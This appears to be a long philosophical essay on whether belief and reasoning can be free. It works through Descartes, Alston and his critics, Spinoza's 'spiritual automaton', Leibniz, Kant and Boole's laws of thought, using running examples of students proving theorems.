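In the *Principles of Philosophy*, published three years after the *Meditations*, Descartes seems to take a different view of credit. He writes in article 37 of part I that we do not praise automata for making all the movements they were designed to make, because they make them necessarily. We praise their builder, who acted freely. In the same way, we deserve more credit for embracing the truth voluntarily than we would if we could not help embracing it. He also says that acting by the will makes a person in a special way the author of what he does, which is ownership in the sense of being the source.

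But six articles later, in article 43, Descartes says that whenever we perceive something clearly, we assent to it spontaneously and cannot doubt it. Does Ruth then deserve any more credit than a mechanical duck for accepting Euclid's proof?

Descartes's 1644 letter to Mesland suggests an answer. He writes that if we see very clearly that something is good for us, and keep thinking about it, we cannot stop desiring it. But the mind hardly ever stays on one thing for more than a moment. Once it leaves the reasons, we remember only that the thing seemed good, and we can then think of some other reason to doubt it. Likewise, nobody could sin while clearly seeing that the act was bad, but people can sin while seeing its badness only confusedly, or while merely remembering that they once judged it bad. Descartes adds that there is merit in doing infallibly what we see we must do, because we can't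 always attend perfectly and it is to our credit when we do.

If the same is true of proofs, Ruth cannot doubt the theorem while she has the steps in mind. An hour later, she remembers only that she was convinced. She might then wonder whether she overlooked something, and suspend judgement until she can work through the proof again. She deserves credit for keeping her attention on the proof, which an automaton does not do.

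The most difficult text is a letter dated 9 February 1645, supposedly also to Mesland, in which Descartes separates two meanings of "indifference". One is the state of a will that no perception of truth or goodness moves in either direction. The other meaning, which he attributes to other people, is a positive power to choose either of two opposites. He says the will has this power even when the reasons are evident. Although "morally speaking" we can hardly go against a very evident reason, "absolutely speaking" we can. We can always hold back from pursuing a clearly known good, or from admitting a clearly perceived truth, provided we think it good to show our freedom by doing so.

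He then distinguishes freedom before an act of will from freedom during it. Before the act, being freer can mean either deciding more easily or making greater use of the power to follow the worse course while seeing the better one. During the act, there is no indifference of either kind, because what someone is doing cannot remain undone while he is doing it. Freedom then consists only in the ease with which the will moves.

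Scholars dispute this text's date, recipient and original language. Thomas Lennon has argued that it may be a memorandum, rather than a letter, about a book on free will by another Jesuit, Denis Petau. It is therefore risky to base an interpretation of Descartes mainly on this page.

### Whether the texts agree

Some readers take the 1645 text at face value and think Descartes was always a libertarian who believed that we can withhold assent even from what we are clearly perceiving. But this would undermine the *Meditations*, where he doubts everything he can and relies on what he cannot doubt. If he could withhold assent from everything, nothing would survive his doubt, and he would never reach the certainty he was after. Kenny raised this objection against Ferdinand Alquié, who held such a view.

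Others think that Descartes changed his mind, from something like compatibilism in 1641 to libertarianism by 1645. Ihara (2021), in *Descartes on the Two Kinds of Indifference*, notes that some scholars cite the letter as evidence for this. They have to explain why he changed his mind, and whether he noticed how the change would affect his theory of knowledge. One suggestion is that he had become more interested in pursuing the good than in searching for truth, and so more interested in our control over what we do.

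C. P. Ragland's reading preserves more of what Descartes wrote. As Jayasekera describes it, Ragland concedes that a clear perception determines the will for as long as it lasts. But he holds that we have the perception only because we earlier chose to pay attention, and that this choice was undetermined. Our power to go either way about the clear truth comes from our power to attend to it or not. This reading fits well with the distinction between freedom before and during an act. It also explains how a wish to show one's freedom could have any effect. Such a wish is not evidence against Euclid's theorem, so it could hardly make Ruth doubt the proof while she follows it, but it could make her look away and start searching for objections.

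I think this timing best reconciles the texts, but it does not make Descartes a libertarian. In the 1644 letter he says that attention lapses because of the nature of the mind, which does not sound like an undetermined choice. A compatibilist can agree that we necessarily assent while we look and that we can doubt once we have looked away, and add that earlier causes determine when we look away. But the compatibilist still has to explain the passage on automata, in which Descartes contrasts acting freely with acting necessarily, and the power to withhold judgement when our perception is unclear, on which the whole defence of God depends. Kenny avoids the second difficulty by treating Descartes as a compatibilist only about clear and distinct perception.

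### Alston's argument and the compatibilist answer

Few philosophers today believe that a separate act of will accompanies every judgement. They do still talk as if people had duties about what to believe, as when someone asks indignantly "How could you have believed that?" William Alston, an American philosopher, argued in 1988 that there are no such duties. Ewa Odoj, in *Doxastic Responsibility and the Challenge of Doxastic Voluntarism*, sets out his reasoning:

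1. If people ought to do something, they must be able to do it.
2. People have no voluntary control over what they believe.
3. So there is nothing that people ought or ought not to believe.

Alston was arguing against a popular account of justification, on which a belief is justified if the believer has violated no intellectual duty in holding it. To show that people cannot believe things at will, he mostly asked readers to try. If someone offered you 500 million dollars to believe that the United States is still a British colony, you could not do it, however much you wanted the money. Alston accepted that people influence their beliefs indirectly, for instance by looking for more evidence or training themselves to be less gullible, but he did not think this gave them the control that a duty to believe would require.

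Bernard Williams had argued earlier that the obstacle is more than psychological. If I could acquire a belief at will, I would know that I could acquire it whether or not it was true. I could then hardly regard it as a belief, because a belief is supposed to represent how things are. Nishi Shah replies that a similar argument would show that nobody can lie freely, because a lie has to aim at deceiving someone. An act can have a built-in aim and still be voluntary. This is a good reply to the general claim that aims exclude freedom, but it does not help the reader of Alston's article win the 500 million dollars, because that reader cannot choose what to believe about the British colony in the way a liar can usually choose whether to lie.

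Alston also assumed that a duty requires an effective choice, meaning that one can either do the thing or not do it. Descartes, and Wolf after him, would disagree, because they do not think Ruth needs the power to reject the theorem. Richard Feldman rejects Alston's first premise for duties that come with a role. A teacher ought to explain things clearly even if he is no good at it, and Feldman thinks people have similar duties as believers.

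Matthias Steup attacks the second premise by appealing to compatibilism. Compatibilists hold that people act freely when they weigh reasons and do what the reasons favour, even if their action is determined. People also weigh evidence and believe what it favours. So, Steup argues, if compatibilism is true, most belief is voluntary, and a person whose evidence fully determines her belief can still hold it freely. His opponents object that most beliefs do not come from weighing anything. The woman at the window, for example, did not deliberate about whether the street was dry. Sharon Ryan points out that people also do many voluntary things without deliberating, such as pressing particular keys as they type.

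In *Freedom and (theoretical) Reason*, Schmitt (2015) attributes two claims to Steup. The first is that compatibilism in general implies that belief is voluntary. The second is that this follows from a particular form of compatibilism, which explains control as responsiveness to reasons. She argues that he establishes neither, and that the impossibility of epistemic akrasia counts against the second. Akrasia is acting against one's own better judgement, as when a man judges that he should stop drinking but pours himself another glass. Epistemic akrasia would be judging that the evidence shows his brother to be guilty while believing that his brother is innocent. If this is impossible, belief differs from action in the way that matters, because people can defy their reasons for acting but not their reasons for believing.

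I doubt that epistemic akrasia, or knowingly believing against the evidence, is impossible. The woman who got her distrust of weather forecasts from her father thought the habit silly even as it guided her reasoning. Perhaps she only half believed her conclusion, or had not fully admitted to herself that the forecast was good evidence. But suppose Schmitt is right that epistemic akrasia is impossible. Someone who values freedom as submission to truth will answer that belief is then freer than action, because weakness of will can corrupt our actions but not our beliefs. Schmitt does have a point about the word "voluntary". Something that people cannot do or refrain from doing as they choose is not voluntary in the ordinary sense, even if it is free in Descartes's.

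### Gregory and the chicken

Odoj gives an example that helps compare the main alternatives to Steup's view. Several news outlets report that a virus has made chicken meat dangerous for small children. Gregory dislikes cooking, and the one quick dish his child enjoys is made with chicken. He generally trusts these outlets, but this time he says the story is probably nonsense and he will wait for serious scientific evidence. Most people would blame him for serving the chicken, but it is hard to see how they can if he cannot help what he believes and people may act on what they believe.

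Pamela Hieronymi would say that Gregory has settled the question of whether chicken is dangerous. On her view, to believe something is to have settled a question for oneself. She calls considerations that bear on the question, such as the reliability of the reports, constitutive reasons, and to find them convincing is already to believe. Considerations that show only that a belief would be pleasant or useful are extrinsic reasons, which cannot settle the question. This explains why offering people money cannot make them believe that the United States is a colony, since the offer has no bearing on whether it is one.

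She thinks it also explains why people are responsible for beliefs they cannot choose. They control their beliefs by settling questions, and change them by settling the questions differently. This is not the control a person has over an arm, or over a room he decides to rearrange. But because Gregory has settled the question of the chicken, he is answerable for his belief, and in that sense owns it. Other people can ask him for his reasons and criticise him if the reasons are poor.

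Hieronymi's account fits Ruth equally well. She settles the question of the primes when she sees the proof, and she can say why. It does not matter that she could not have settled it otherwise. The account's weak point is its use of the word "control". If Gregory's dislike of cooking determines, without his noticing, which evidence he finds convincing, he seems to have little control over the process, even though he is still the person we should ask about it.

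David Owens, in *Reason without Freedom* (2000), thinks that people are responsible for their beliefs even though neither the will nor reflection controls those beliefs, and that responsibility does not always require control. We hold cowardice and spite against people without asking whether they could have felt otherwise. In the same way, we can hold Gregory's belief against him as lazy or self-serving thinking. One of Owens's reasons for denying that reflection governs belief is that evidence alone never determines how much evidence is enough. That depends on things like how important the question is and how much time we have, but nobody can treat a shortage of time as a reason for thinking that something is true.

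Odoj starts from the same gap and finds freedom in it. A thinker wants to acquire true beliefs and avoid false ones, and these aims can conflict. So she needs what Odoj calls a doxastic strategy, a readiness either to accept the evidence she has or to seek more. Practical circumstances can properly affect this strategy. In another of Odoj's cases, Andrew hears the same news as Gregory and also decides to check it in better sources. His son is severely autistic and eats only pasta with chicken, so a false alarm would leave the boy badly nourished. Andrew demands stronger evidence because he cares about getting the answer right, whereas Gregory does so because he does not want to believe the answer he expects. Odoj calls what Gregory does doxastic self-deception, and notes that two people could look the same to an observer while only one of them was guilty of it.

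Self-deception does not sound much like freedom, since Gregory cannot do it knowingly. If he told himself "I am raising my standards because I hate cooking", the deception would fail. Odoj answers that people can also think about their own thinking. Gregory could have noticed his motive and corrected for it, so he could have believed otherwise, and this ability makes him responsible. The same answer applies to honest mistakes, such as a hasty error in arithmetic.

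Odoj wants her account to satisfy an incompatibilist, and I am not sure that it does. If determinism is true and the consequence argument works, Gregory never had a choice about whether to stop and examine his motives. She has described an ability to reflect, which a compatibilist can also accept. Her account also helps little with Ruth's case, because once a proof is complete, the question of how much evidence to demand no longer arises. Aquinas would have expected this, since he held that we have power over assent exactly where the evidence leaves room for doubt.

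All three philosophers can blame Gregory, but they would criticise him differently. Hieronymi would ask him to defend his belief about the chicken. Owens would say that the belief shows something bad about him, whether or not he could have avoided it. Odoj would tell him that he could have caught himself. If Gregory could not notice his own motives, Odoj would have to blame him less, as she does young children, but Owens would not.

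### Whether reasoning is something we do

Descartes, on Ragland's reading, holds that our power over belief lies in directing our attention. Galen Strawson comes to a similar view about thinking in general in *Mental Ballistics* (2003). He argues that a person working on a problem can set her mind to it and bring her mind back when it wanders, but then can only wait for something to come to her. The thoughts that follow, including the conclusion, happen in her and are not actions she performs. Trying to remember a name or think of a rhyme is a familiar example. Strawson does not say that this makes the conclusion any less reasonable or any less hers.

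Philosophers who regard inference as an act think he has left out what distinguishes inference from other sequences of thoughts. If Tom thinks about prime numbers and then about his lunch, he has not inferred the second thought from the first. Paul Boghossian, in *What Is Inference?* (2014), says someone who infers takes the premises to support the conclusion, and draws the conclusion because of this. Ruth concludes that a prime is missing from the list because none of the listed primes divides the new number exactly, so her part in the reasoning continues after she sets her mind to the problem.

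Boghossian's condition raises the threat of a well-known regress. If taking the premises to support the conclusion is one more belief, Ruth seems to need another inference to get from that belief to the conclusion, and then another, without end. Boghossian has suggested in response that following a rule of inference may be basic and impossible to explain in other terms. That may be right, but it will not persuade someone who already suspects that the conclusion simply occurs to Ruth.

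Strawson might also accept that Ruth draws the conclusion because of the premises, and say that this is still something that happens to her, only in a more orderly way. Long division is a harder case for him. A pupil who divides 1,001 by 7 keeps choosing what to do next, writes down each remainder, and can go back and check a step that looks wrong. Strawson would say that she turns her mind to one small topic after another, and that each answer simply comes to her. On that account, she still does a lot in a sum with many steps. But she cannot choose whether 7 goes into 10 once or twice, and if an action must be something a person can decide not to do, then seeing that it goes once is not an action. Hieronymi would not require that. The pupil has settled the question and can be asked for her reasons, as her teacher will do if she writes down 2 by mistake.

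## Spinoza's mind, an automaton that follows its own laws

The Dutch philosopher Baruch Spinoza (1632–1677) came close to the opposite of Strawson's view that a conclusion is something that happens to a thinker. He denied free will and held that everything in nature, including every thought, happens necessarily. Yet he believed that people can be free, and that they are freest when they understand something and cannot help drawing the conclusion, because the conclusion is then their own doing.

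### The automaton

Spinoza introduces the automaton in section 85 of the *Treatise on the Emendation of the Intellect*, an unfinished early work. He says the ancients knew that true knowledge proceeds from causes to effects, but as far as he knows they never thought of the soul as acting by fixed laws, like "an immaterial automaton" (Project Gutenberg's English translation) or "spiritual automaton" (other translations). In the seventeenth century an automaton was anything that moves itself, such as a clock, so the word was less insulting than it sounds now. Still, Descartes had used automata as his example of things that earn no praise, whereas Spinoza used the word to describe the mind at its best.

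Spinoza's example is the idea of a sphere. To form it, he invents a cause, a rotating semicircle. Perhaps no sphere in nature ever formed this way, but the idea is still true, and a thinker can deduce more from it without looking at a sphere. For instance, every point on the arc stays the same distance from the centre as it turns, so every point on the sphere's surface is equally far from the centre. In a note to the treatise, which some editions call *On the Improvement of the Understanding*, he says that as soon as the soul has a true conception of a thing, it goes on to reproduce that thing's effects in thought.

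Much of our thinking comes instead from what Spinoza calls "imagination", his term for all the ideas that come to us through the body, including sense perception and memory. When a man smells bread and thinks of his grandmother, his ideas follow laws too, but not the laws of the understanding, and Spinoza says the mind is passive in this sequence. In the same treatise, he says that if someone asserts that Peter exists without knowing whether he does, the assertion is not true as far as that person is concerned, even if Peter exists. This is an odd way to use the word "true", but it shows that Spinoza cared about how a person arrives at a belief as well as whether it is correct.

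### How a conclusion can be necessary and one's own

Spinoza's main work, the *Ethics*, imitates Euclid by proceeding from definitions and axioms to proofs. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Spinoza* quotes its definitions of free and compelled things. A free thing "exists from the necessity of its nature alone", and nothing else makes it act as it does. A compelled thing is one that something else determines to exist and act. By these definitions, both kinds of thing act necessarily, and they differ in whether that necessity comes from their own nature or from something else.

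An adequate cause is one through which we can clearly and distinctly perceive its effect. If we need something else to understand the effect, the cause is only partial. A person *acts*, in Spinoza's sense, when she is the adequate cause of something, and undergoes it when she is only a partial cause.

An adequate idea has all the marks of a true idea when we consider it in itself, without comparing it with its object. This definition does not mention causes, but Robinson (2022), in *Spinoza and the Possibility of Adequate Ideas*, shows that Spinoza later adds a causal test. An idea is adequate in a mind only if that mind also has adequate ideas of its causes. Spinoza compares inadequate ideas to conclusions without premises. The same belief can therefore be adequate in one mind and inadequate in another. Ruth, the student who saw at once that there is no largest prime, might prove that the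 angles of a triangle add up to two right angles. Tom, who could not follow Euclid, might measure a few triangles with a protractor and believe the same thing without understanding why it is true.

Spinoza also rejects Descartes's view that the will accepts or rejects ideas in a separate act. He says that having an idea already involves affirming something. A child who imagines a winged horse, and has no other idea that excludes it, believes in the horse. Adults don't, because they know things about horses that rule it out. When people seem to suspend judgement, Spinoza thinks they are only noticing that their idea is inadequate.

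Ruth's proof draws a line through the top corner of the triangle, parallel to the base. Because the lines are parallel, the angle between the new line and the left side equals the left-hand angle at the base, and the same holds on the right. These two angles and the one at the top fill a straight line, which makes two right angles. Spinoza's account of what happens when she follows this can be set out in steps:

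1. Ruth has adequate ideas of triangles and parallel lines.
2. Whatever follows in a mind from its adequate ideas is also adequate in that mind (*Ethics* II, proposition 40). So her idea that the angles make two right angles is adequate.
3. To have this idea is already to affirm it, so she needs no further act of will to reach the conclusion.
4. We can understand why she affirms it from her own adequate ideas alone. She is therefore its adequate cause, which means that she acts.
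5. Nothing except her own nature determines her in this act, so in this act she is free.

The conclusion is necessary throughout, since it had to follow from her ideas. Someone who thinks freedom requires alternative possibilities will reject Spinoza's definition of freedom, but will not find a later step where he covertly adds or removes such possibilities.

Step 5 stretches the definition, because a free thing must also *exist* by its own nature alone, and Ruth owes her existence to her parents. Strictly, only God is free. Cooney (2020), in *A Model of Human Nature We May Look to*, adds that Spinoza thinks people can never escape changes that come from outside them. Most commentators have therefore concluded that his "free man", who lives by reason alone, is an impossible ideal. Cooney disagrees, and describes the free man as a real human being who depends on other people to thrive. The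 argument works if some of Ruth's thoughts are free, even if she is not a free man in either sense.

Few of a mind's conclusions may be free in Spinoza's sense. The woman at the window saw that the street was dry, so her premise came from what he calls imagination. Her inference that it had not rained was faultless, but she was not the adequate cause of that belief. Spinoza is stricter here than others who think of freedom as submission to truth, because he requires a person to understand why the thing is true.

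### The triangle in the letter to Blyenbergh

In January 1665 Spinoza wrote to Willem van Blyenbergh, a Dutch merchant who had read his textbook on Descartes. In *Letter 34 (21) Spinoza to Blyenbergh*, he explains that freedom consists in the way we affirm or deny, not in indifference. If we know God's nature, affirming that God exists follows from our own nature as necessarily as the sum of a triangle's angles follows from the nature of the triangle. He adds that "we are never more free, than when we affirm a thing in this way".

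The triangle is only a comparison here, since we are affirming that God exists. Spinoza is also explaining what Descartes meant, after saying that he himself allows the mind less freedom than Descartes did. But two paragraphs later he uses the same point to defend himself.

Blyenbergh complained that Spinoza made people like plants and stones by making them so dependent on God. The comparison with a triangle might seem to prove him right, because a triangle has its angles by its own nature and nobody would call it free. Spinoza replies that we should consider the most reasonable creatures, not plants, to see what dependence on God involves. He could have added that a triangle does not do anything, whereas Ruth affirms the theorem and understands why she does.

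Blyenbergh said he could doubt a proof. He told Spinoza that he followed two rules, the clear conceptions of his intellect and the word of God, and that when they conflicted he doubted his intellect. He admitted that by the first rule alone he would have had to agree with much of what Spinoza had written. Spinoza said that once he had a firm proof, he could not doubt it. Schneider, in *A Spiritual Automaton* (2013), takes this to be Spinoza's clearest account of his trust in reason. On Schneider's reading, Spinoza assents as a spiritual automaton, not by a voluntary act that deserves praise or criticism.

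Blyenbergh was the same kind of automaton as Spinoza, and neither man chose what to accept. In the treatise, Spinoza explains that we never doubt a thing because of the thing itself, but because of some other idea that is not clear enough. Country people do not wonder whether the sun is bigger than it looks until they learn that the senses can deceive them. In the same way, Blyenbergh's beliefs about Scripture made him doubt proofs. Spinoza even concedes that if he believed God spoke more clearly through Scripture than through the understanding, he would have to do as Blyenbergh did.

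This makes the disagreement hard to resolve. As Schneider observes, a proof that reason is reliable will hardly convince a reader who questions the authority of reason. Spinoza saw no point in sending Blyenbergh more arguments and tried to end the correspondence.

### The stone that thinks it is free

Nine years later, in a letter to Georg Schuller, Spinoza described a very different case, a thrown stone that keeps moving after it has left the hand. If the stone could think as it flew, and knew that it was striving to keep moving, it would believe that it was completely free and that it kept going only because it wanted to. Spinoza says the freedom people boast of is just like this, since they are conscious of their desires but ignorant of the causes. A baby thinks it freely wants milk, and a drunk thinks he is freely saying things he will regret when sober.

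Ruth's feeling of freedom doesn't show that she is different from the stone, because the stone would feel the same. The illusion also persists after we learn the truth. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Spinoza's comparison with the sun, which still looks about two hundred feet away to people who know the true distance. Ruth differs from the stone because we can explain her belief in the theorem using only the parallel line and the three angles, all of which she has in mind, whereas we can't explain the stone's motion without mentioning the person who threw it.

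Yet in the same letter Spinoza writes that external causes determine every created thing to exist and to act as it does. Ruth is a created thing, so external causes seem to determine her existence and actions too.

### Whether anyone has an adequate idea

This is the difficulty that Robinson calls the External Cause Objection. He presents it as three claims that cannot all be true:

- Adequacy: if an idea is adequate in a finite mind, none of its causes, however remote, is outside that mind.
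- Possibility: human minds can have adequate ideas.
- Externality: every idea in a finite mind has causes outside that mind.

Spinoza seems committed to all of them. The causal test leads to the first because it also applies to each cause of the idea, and to the causes of those causes. He says that everyone has some adequate ideas. He also holds that every finite thing has a finite cause, which has another finite cause, and so on without end. If ideas are finite things, Ruth's grasp of parallel lines goes back to her teacher's drawing on the board, then to the teacher's own schooling, and eventually to things Ruth has never heard of.

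Jonathan Bennett suggested that Spinoza meant only the immediate causes of an idea. Robinson objects that an adequate idea could then rest on an inadequate one. Ruth's theorem might follow directly from her idea of parallel lines, but if that idea came from outside and she only half understood it, she would only half understand the theorem. Matthew Kisner proposes instead that ideas can be more or less adequate, though he admits this is not the most natural reading of Spinoza.

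Robinson thinks Spinoza answered the objection himself. In 1666 his friend Johan Bouwmeester asked whether our thoughts, like our bodies, are subject to chance. Spinoza replied that our clear and distinct perceptions can arise only from other clear and distinct perceptions in us, and have no cause outside us. So he denied Externality. The endless chain of causes applies to what he calls singular things, which are finite and exist for a limited time. Robinson argues that adequate ideas are not singular things. They represent what is the same everywhere and always, such as extension itself, or the fact that all bodies either move or rest. No finite cause produced these features of the world or our ideas of them. Every mind has such ideas by nature, although it is unaware of most of them, and they all derive from the idea of God's essence, which is its own cause.

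This removes the contradiction, but it also implies that a houseplant has adequate ideas, since Spinoza thinks there is a mind corresponding to every body. Robinson also accepts that something timeless cannot be the sole cause of an event at a particular time. A mind is therefore the complete cause only of the unchanging relations among its adequate ideas, and a partial cause of whatever it does on a given day. Suppose Ruth works through the proof on a Tuesday afternoon. The conclusion follows entirely because of her own ideas, but she draws it on Tuesday partly because of the school timetable.

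Step 4 was a stronger claim, since it made Ruth the adequate cause of affirming the theorem. But Robinson's result may be roughly what we should want. People who ask whether a conclusion is Ruth's own usually want to know whether she reached it by understanding the proof. Her teacher's drawing explains why she was thinking about triangles that afternoon, but the fact that he drew it is no reason to believe the theorem. If she had taken his word for the theorem, he would be part of her reason for believing it, and the conclusion would be less her own. On this account, ownership as source requires that a conclusion come from what the thinker understands, but not that she made herself.

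### Leibniz's contingent automaton

In the *Theodicy* (1710), Leibniz, who had visited Spinoza in 1676, also calls the human soul a kind of spiritual automaton, in which everything is certain and determined beforehand. But he thinks a free act must meet three conditions. The agent must understand what she is deliberating about (intelligence), the act must originate in her (spontaneity), and its opposite must not involve a contradiction (contingency).

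He could easily account for spontaneity, because he believed that created things never really act on each other and that each soul produces all its states from its own nature, in a harmony that God arranged in advance. Nothing outside Ruth except God would then cause any of her ideas, so the External Cause Objection would largely disappear. But her toothache would be as spontaneous as her proof, so only intelligence could make the proof freer.

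Leibniz rejected Spinoza's view that nothing in nature is contingent. In *Making the Case for God in terms of his Justice*, a short Latin companion to the *Theodicy*, he distinguishes two kinds of necessity. A thing is metaphysically necessary if its opposite implies a contradiction, and morally necessary if its opposite is merely unfitting. In Leibniz's view, God always chooses what is most fitting, and his inability to choose worse makes his freedom more perfect. But if only one world had been possible, God would have had nothing to choose, and we would have no reason to praise him for choosing well.

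In Leibniz's phrase, human reasons incline without necessitating. If Ruth hates being late and knows that the bus is slow, she will certainly take the train. Someone who knew her well enough could be sure of it, but her taking the bus would involve no contradiction.

It is less clear how this helps with the theorem. A Euclidean triangle whose angles add up to more than two right angles *is* a contradiction, so the reasons for the theorem seem to do more than incline Ruth to accept it. Leibniz can reply that although the theorem is necessary, Ruth's accepting it on Tuesday afternoon is not, since she might have been asleep or lost track of which angle was which.

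Even this fits awkwardly with Leibniz's own logic. He held that the complete concept of a person contains everything true of that person, so Ruth's would include her accepting the theorem on Tuesday. He usually answered that nobody could prove this from her concept in a finite number of steps, whereas the theorem has a short proof.

A further proposition is harder for him than either of these: if Ruth sees clearly that the opposite of the theorem is contradictory, she accepts the theorem. It is difficult to describe a possible world in which she sees the contradiction but does not accept the theorem. If no such world exists, the only remaining contingency is whether she comes to see the contradiction. Ragland similarly located Descartes's freedom in the thinker's attention.

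Contingency of this kind is also very common. Leibniz's version of Spinoza's stone is a compass needle that enjoys pointing north and does not notice the magnetic forces that turn it. A needle pointing south would involve no contradiction, so the needle's turning is as contingent as Ruth's inference. Contingency also does not answer the consequence argument. The laws of nature may well be contingent, but it does not follow that Ruth has any choice about them.

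Garcia (2022), in *Leibniz on Agential Contingency and Inclining but not Necessitating Reasons*, proposes a kind of contingency that the needle lacks, since it considers no options and makes no judgements. On his reading, a person acts freely in so far as she weighs several options and brings herself to take the one that seems best, and could have taken any of the others had it seemed best. Garcia uses this to explain how reasons incline without necessitating. Ruth could have taken the bus in this sense, because she would have been able to take it if she had judged it the better choice.

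This account works well for taking the train, but not for proving theorems. The test is what Ruth could have done *if she had concluded otherwise*, so it takes her conclusion as given. If we apply it to the conclusion itself, we learn only that she could have concluded otherwise if she had, which is true of everyone and proves nothing. The test works better for the steps she takes to reach the conclusion, such as drawing the parallel line through the top corner when she could have tried another construction.

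### Kant's turnspit

Immanuel Kant thought none of this amounted to freedom. In the *Critique of Practical Reason* (1788), he says it makes no difference whether matter drives an automaton or, as in Leibniz, ideas do. If our freedom consists only in being moved by inner states, he argues, it is no better than that of a turnspit, a machine for roasting meat that also turns by itself once someone has wound it up.

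Kant's argument for this resembles the consequence argument. Whatever happens in time has grounds at an earlier time that make it necessary, and the past is no longer in anyone's power. So when a man steals, the grounds of his theft are already out of his control, even if they were his own thoughts and desires. Kant nevertheless believed that the thief could have refrained. He concluded that time belongs only to the way things appear to us, and that the thief as he is in himself is outside it.

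Kant's comparison to a turnspit was about moral action, but it fits Ruth uncomfortably well, since her teacher could be said to have wound her up. A Spinozist might answer that a turnspit keeps turning when there is no meat on it, whereas Ruth would have stopped if the line she drew had not been parallel to the base. That is true, and a believer in reasons-responsiveness would give the same answer. But Kant could reply that even a turnspit that stopped when the meat was done would need someone to wind it.

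The Spinozist does better to question the premise about time. Ruth accepts the theorem because three angles fill a straight line, which is not a past event beyond her control. If Robinson is right, her adequate ideas do not belong to the chain of finite causes, so nothing earlier in time determined what follows from them. Kant also had to look outside time for freedom, but he found it in a self that nobody can know, whereas the Spinozist finds it in a proof that Ruth can explain to Tom. A Spinozist could also accept Kant's view that reason must regard itself as the author of its principles, since she thinks the laws of the understanding belong to the mind's own nature.

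Kant can still insist that Ruth's inference on Tuesday was an event in time with grounds in the past, and Robinson would agree. But what, then, is Ruth missing? If it is the power to deny the theorem while holding the whole proof clearly in mind, using it would make her a worse mathematician.

The reply is much weaker for the thief, and for Tom. If Tom misreads his protractor and concludes that the angles add up to 190 degrees, he does not understand why he believes it. The Spinozist cannot call his conclusion free, and so cannot blame him in the way that Kant wanted to blame the thief. Spinoza accepted this consequence. His letter about the stone replied to objections from Schuller's friend Ehrenfried Walther von Tschirnhaus, who had said that necessity would excuse all wickedness. Spinoza answered that wicked people are no less harmful, and no less to be feared, when they are wicked from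 necessity.

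## Boole's reasoner, governed by mathematical laws it can break

Spinoza believed that a mind that understands something follows its own laws and cannot do otherwise. The English mathematician George Boole (1815–1864) also believed that the mind has laws, and he wrote them as equations, but he was struck by how often people break them. Boole taught himself advanced mathematics and became a professor at Cork in 1849. In *An Investigation of the Laws of Thought* (1854), he looked for the laws of the mental operations by which people reason. Most of the book is about logic and probability, but in the last chapter he asks what kind of laws these are and whether a mind subject to them can be free.

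### Reasoning as algebra

In Boole's algebra a letter stands for a class of things instead of a number. If x stands for white things and y for sheep, then xy stands for white sheep, the things that belong to both classes. The order makes no difference, so xy = yx, as in ordinary algebra. But if we pick out the white things and then pick out the white things among those, we still have the same things. So xx = x, or

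x² = x.

Boole illustrates the equation x = x² with the phrase "good, good men", which means the same as "good men". Only the numbers 0 and 1 satisfy this equation. Boole uses 1 for everything under discussion and 0 for nothing, so 1 − x stands for everything that is not x. Subtracting x² from both sides gives x − x² = 0, or x(1 − x) = 0, which means that nothing is both x and not x. Aristotle had considered this the most certain of all principles, and Boole derived it from a simple equation.

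To say that all x are y is to say that if we pick out the y's from among the x's, we get all the x's back. In symbols, x = xy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *George Boole* traces this form to his first book on logic, from 1847. In 1854 he preferred x = vy, where v is some unspecified class, but the older form is easier to follow. Let x be whales, y mammals and z animals that breathe air. Then we can reason as follows:

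1. x = xy. All whales are mammals.
2. y = yz. All mammals breathe air.
3. x = x(yz), putting yz for y in step 1.
4. x = (xy)z, regrouping the letters.
5. x = xz, putting x for xy, by step 1. All whales breathe air.

Step 4 needs a rule about grouping that Boole never stated.

Suppose that Tom, the student who could not follow Euclid, argues that all whales breathe air, all mammals breathe air, and so all whales are mammals. His premises and conclusion are true, and he may well feel that he has proved something. If x is whales, y is animals that breathe air and z is mammals, his premises are x = xy and z = zy, and his conclusion is x = xz. When x = 1, y = 1 and z = 0, the premises become 1 = 1 × 1 and 0 = 0 × 1, which are true, but the conclusion becomes 1 = 1 × 0, which is false. So the conclusion does not follow from the premises. These values describe a whale that breathes air and is not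 a mammal. No such whale exists, but penguins breathe air and are not mammals, and an argument of the same form would lead to the false conclusion that all penguins are mammals.

The test works in general because, as Boole observed, an algebra whose letters can only be 0 or 1 has exactly the same laws as his logic. Burris (2022), in *Annotated Logic Chapters from Boole's Algebra of Logic*, calls this the Rule of 0 and 1. An argument from some equations to another is valid in Boole's system exactly when it holds for every assignment of 0 or 1 to its letters. Tom's argument fails for one of the eight assignments. The first argument holds for all eight, because when x is 1, its premises force y and then z to be 1, and when x is 0, its conclusion is 0 = 0.

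Boole thought that his equations described what the mind does, such as when it turns its attention from sheep in general to white sheep. He thought that we can see a general law of reasoning with certainty from a single example, whereas repeated observation only makes a law of physics more probable. Burris doubts that Boole discovered anything significant about how the mind works. He also points out that the correct laws for more powerful systems of logic are hard to find. The German logician Gottlob Frege's system seemed right when people tried it on common examples, until Bertrand Russell discovered that it was inconsistent. Boole's equations are far simpler, and nobody has found a contradiction in the argument about whales.

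### Laws that do not compel

In section 6 of his last chapter, Boole imagines someone who knows physics but has never reflected on his own mind, and who now learns that its laws are mathematical. This person would probably suppose that thoughts follow one another as necessarily as the positions of the planets do. In astronomy, we use equations to calculate later positions from earlier ones, and the planets turn out to be where we calculated. In a valid argument, we use the laws of logic to derive a conclusion from premises. If people always drew the conclusion that followed, Boole thinks that mind and matter would be alike in being governed by necessity.

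The laws Boole discovered are laws of correct reasoning, and he says that people break them all the time. Planets do not break the law of gravitation. When Uranus strayed from its predicted path, astronomers looked for something else pulling on it, and in 1846 they found Neptune. So the laws of reasoning must have a different kind of authority, one that does not force anyone to obey. They resemble a speed limit, which remains in force when a motorist ignores it. The comparison is imperfect because people set speed limits and can repeal them, whereas Boole thought that we discover the laws of reasoning rather than make them.

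Boole then supposes, for the sake of argument, that every thought is necessary, including every mistake. Right reasoning would result from one group of mental laws, and mistakes would occur when other laws interfered with them. Tom's argument might go wrong because he already believes that whales are mammals and so doesn't check his reasoning. Boole replies that the laws of right reasoning would still differ from the others, because a train of thought that follows them alone is always right, and we regard any interference with them as a violation. Nothing in physics corresponds to this. If an outside force stops a crystal from growing, the force and the crystal both follow laws of nature, and we have no reason to say that only the crystal's laws should have been followed.

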